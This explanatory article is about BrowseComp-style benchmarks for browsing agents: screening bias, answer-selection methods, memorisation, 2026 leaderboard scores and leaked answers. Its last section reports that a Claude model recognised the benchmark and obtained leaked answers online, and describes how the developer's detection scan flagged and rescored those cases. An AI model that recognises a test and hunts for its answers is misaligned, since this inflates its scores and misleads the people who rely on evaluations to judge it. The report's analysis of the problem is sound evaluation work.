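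Scores also depend on the search tool. Switching from BM25 to the Qwen3 retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and more than doubled GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-4.1 made slightly fewer searches. A better retriever can evidently make up for some lack of persistence, since the agent needs fewer tries to find a useful page.

These figures come from an artificial setting, with a document collection that is tiny compared with the web. Each search returned only five documents, and the agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contained it, so the agent had to work it out from other evidence or already know it. But scores on the original BrowseComp also depend on both the model and the search tool, which each developer chooses for itself.

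### How screening shaped the scores

GPT-4o's 1.9% is also low because the trainers kept only questions that it had failed. If GPT-4o always gave the same answer to the same question, and OpenAI had run it the same way both times, it would have scored zero. The 24 or so questions it got right are presumably ones it failed during screening but happened to answer correctly in the test.

Suppose a model never solves 50 of 100 draft questions and solves each of the other 50 on 40% of its attempts. It should solve about 20 during screening, and the trainers throw those out. It can sometimes solve 30 of the remaining 80, so on a second run it should get about 12 right, or 15%, compared with 20% on the unscreened drafts. Screening would lower a more consistent model's score further. If the model solved 20 of the drafts every time and the other 80 never, its score would fall from 20% to zero.

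Suppose a second model, which the trainers did not use for screening, also solves 20% of the drafts, independently of which ones the first model solves. Removing the questions the first model solved leaves the second model's score at 20%. BrowseComp would then rank it above the first model even though the two are equally good. In practice, models tend to solve the same questions, so screening on one will also lower the scores of others, though by less.

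GPT-4o's score is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do on hard web questions that hadn't been screened against it. The same bias affects Deep Research's score, because an earlier version was also used to screen out questions it could answer. The released version would probably have scored above 51.5% on the draft questions before screening.

### Choosing among repeated attempts

Since an agent that fails once may succeed on another run, a developer can have it attempt each question several times and submit one of the answers. The developer has to choose without seeing the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on their sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, after correcting the errors they had found in it. These are the results for GPT-5-mini with four attempts per question:

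| Method | Answer submitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | The only one | 49.5% |
| Majority vote | The most frequent answer | 49.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The answer with the largest total confidence | 57.5% |
| Highest confidence | The answer from the most confident attempt | 59.5% |

The methods can select different answers. Suppose two attempts at the coral question return the same paper about kelp, with confidences of 50% and 45%. A third returns the coral paper at 90%, and a fourth returns a paper about tides at 20%. The majority vote selects the kelp paper because it was returned twice and the others once. The weighted vote also selects the kelp paper, because its confidences add up to 95 and the coral paper has 90. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence selects the coral paper.

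Majority voting works well when right answers agree and wrong ones differ. On BrowseComp-Plus, the right answer may appear in only one of four attempts, while a wrong answer that fits most of the clues appears in two. An agent that has found the right answer has probably seen pages that confirm the clues. Its reported confidence can reflect that evidence, which majority voting doesn't use.

Choosing the answer with the highest confidence can work even though many models are badly calibrated, because it only requires right answers to get higher confidences than wrong ones. A model that reports 95% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong is overconfident, yet this method would always pick a right answer if there was one. When at least one of GPT-5-mini's four answers was right, the method chose a right one 97.6% of the time.

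If the method finds 97.6% of the available right answers and scores 59.5%, then only about 61% of the questions had a right answer among the four attempts. Better selection could therefore add only about 1.5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which checks each candidate against every clue, scored 60.5% with four attempts and 70.0% with sixteen. Majority voting's score barely changed as the number of attempts increased.

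The ranking of the methods isn't entirely stable. For Gemini 3 Flash, the weighted vote scored 64.0% and picking the answer with the highest confidence scored 63.5%, a difference of one question. Majority voting did help a little, raising the score from 60.5% to 62.5%. Still, GPT-5-mini gained ten percentage points with no change to the model, so a score from several attempts is not comparable with one from a single attempt.

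### How much a model already knows

A model might also answer a question from memory and use the web only to check. *LiveBrowseComp*, which appeared in May 2026, tested for this by removing all tools (closed-book). Without them, MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, a measure called pass@4.

That score is surprisingly high for a test of browsing, but pass@4 is a generous measure. It counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right, even if the model can't identify which one. If MiniMax M2.5 had the same chance on every question, a chance of about 14% per attempt would produce a pass@4 of 44.5%. If it always solved the same questions, its single-attempt score would also be 44.5%. The true single-attempt score is somewhere between these two figures.

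The total score with tools can hide large differences in what models know. Search raised MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%.

A model that answers a question correctly closed-book may have memorised a leaked answer, or it may have combined underlying facts learned in training. When the same model had tools, it could have found the answer independently instead of relying on memory.

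The second experiment tested what agents do when searching cannot confirm anything. The researchers removed from the BrowseComp-Plus collection every document that supported a clue or contained the answer. The agents could still search, but the remaining documents were irrelevant or misleading. Many were distractors, which look relevant but don't support the answer. Chen and colleagues had collected these by splitting each question into simpler queries and saving the Google results.

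The agents did much worse with the evidence removed than they did closed-book, though they should have done about as well if they had simply fallen back on memory. Across six models, average pass@4 was 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% with the evidence removed. Kimi K2.6's score dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%, and that of MiniMax M2.5, which had done best from memory, dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. The comparison may not be exact, because the test with the evidence removed used BrowseComp-Plus, while 44.5% is also MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score on BrowseComp itself. But a difference in the questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

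*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches turn up nothing useful. That seems too harsh, because on the real web a true answer to one of these questions normally has some support. An agent that finds none for its guess has some reason to doubt it, particularly when other candidates keep appearing in the results. The experiment shows that misleading results can draw agents away from right answers, but not how often agents depend on memory when the evidence is available.

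The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. Some of this will be guessing from memory. But a solver also starts from their own idea when they decide to look for interviews with marine biologists who trained as musicians, and BrowseComp is supposed to reward that creativity. More worryingly, after retrieving a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

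The strongest evidence that memory raises BrowseComp scores comes from *LiveBrowseComp*, a set of 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the set. The researchers left out major world events, which models might pick up quickly through later training. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the models' ranking changed.

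Harder questions could cause the same drop, but people solved about 30% of both sets, so the new questions were not much harder for human searchers. They could still be harder for agents, for example if an agent's search tool is slow to index new pages. Even so, a good part of the 25-to-40-point drop probably reflects knowledge the models already had.

### Scores in 2026

Steel.dev's public leaderboard of browsing agents lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9% in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 90.1% in April 2026. Trainers had used neither model to screen the questions, so screening does not explain the rise. BrowseComp scores took about a year to reach the level at which SimpleQA had stopped being useful for comparing search agents.

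The table gives some of the highest scores that developers had reported by October 2026. The Claude Mythos 5 scores also appear in a comparison by R&D World (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | Score | Reported | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, multi-agent | 93.3% | June 2026 | Several agents working at the same time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | July 2026 | Four agents in parallel |
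| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September 2026 | One agent; best score at any effort setting |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | July 2026 | Maximum effort; condenses its history after 300,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | July 2026 | One agent with search, page fetching and code execution; up to 10 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | July 2026 | One model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | June 2026 | One agent with search, page fetching and code execution; up to 10 million tokens |

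Steel.dev's entries for the OpenAI systems and Kimi K3 don't list the tools those systems used, and none of the entries for these systems gives the number of attempts per question. That makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between two scores comes from the models.

Using several agents raised the score by 5.3 points for Mythos 5 and 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The team still has to settle on one answer, so this isn't the same as pass@4. In one setup Anthropic tested with Opus 5, a lead agent could create any number of helpers, but only the lead's final submission counted.

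How an agent manages its history can affect its score even more. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search soon exceeds the limit. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at 78.6% with a strategy called "discard-all" and 69.0% with a simpler way of condensing its history. Kimi K3, which can hold a million tokens, gained less than a point from condensing.

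Small differences near the top mean little, because with 1,266 questions and a score of about 91%, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, which covers most of the gaps between neighbours in the table. Results for the same model also vary between testers. OpenAI reports 87.4% for Claude Fable 5, while Steel.dev lists 88.0%, measured by the company Thinking Machines. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, measured 89.0% for Opus 5 in August 2026, using Perplexity's search engine and a budget of 25 turns. The 95% range for that result, 86.2% to 91.3%, includes the 90.8% in the table.

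Scores also have little room left to improve. The best one leaves about 85 questions wrong. If 3% of all questions have a faulty reference answer or a second valid answer that the judge rejects, those flaws could account for up to 38 of the 85.

### Leaked answers

Answers to BrowseComp questions have leaked onto the public web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that the model had recognised the test and obtained the answers. The effect on the published score was small. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, an improved detection system flagged three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

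In the multi-agent run, the system flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent that comes across a leaked answer may well have been able to solve the problem without it.

Anthropic later ran a similar scan on its comparison of single-agent and multi-agent runs of Opus 5 and counted every flagged problem as wrong. Such a scan can catch an answer that an agent finds during the test, but it may miss one that the model learned in training, because the transcript may show only what looks like a lucky first guess and a search that confirms it.
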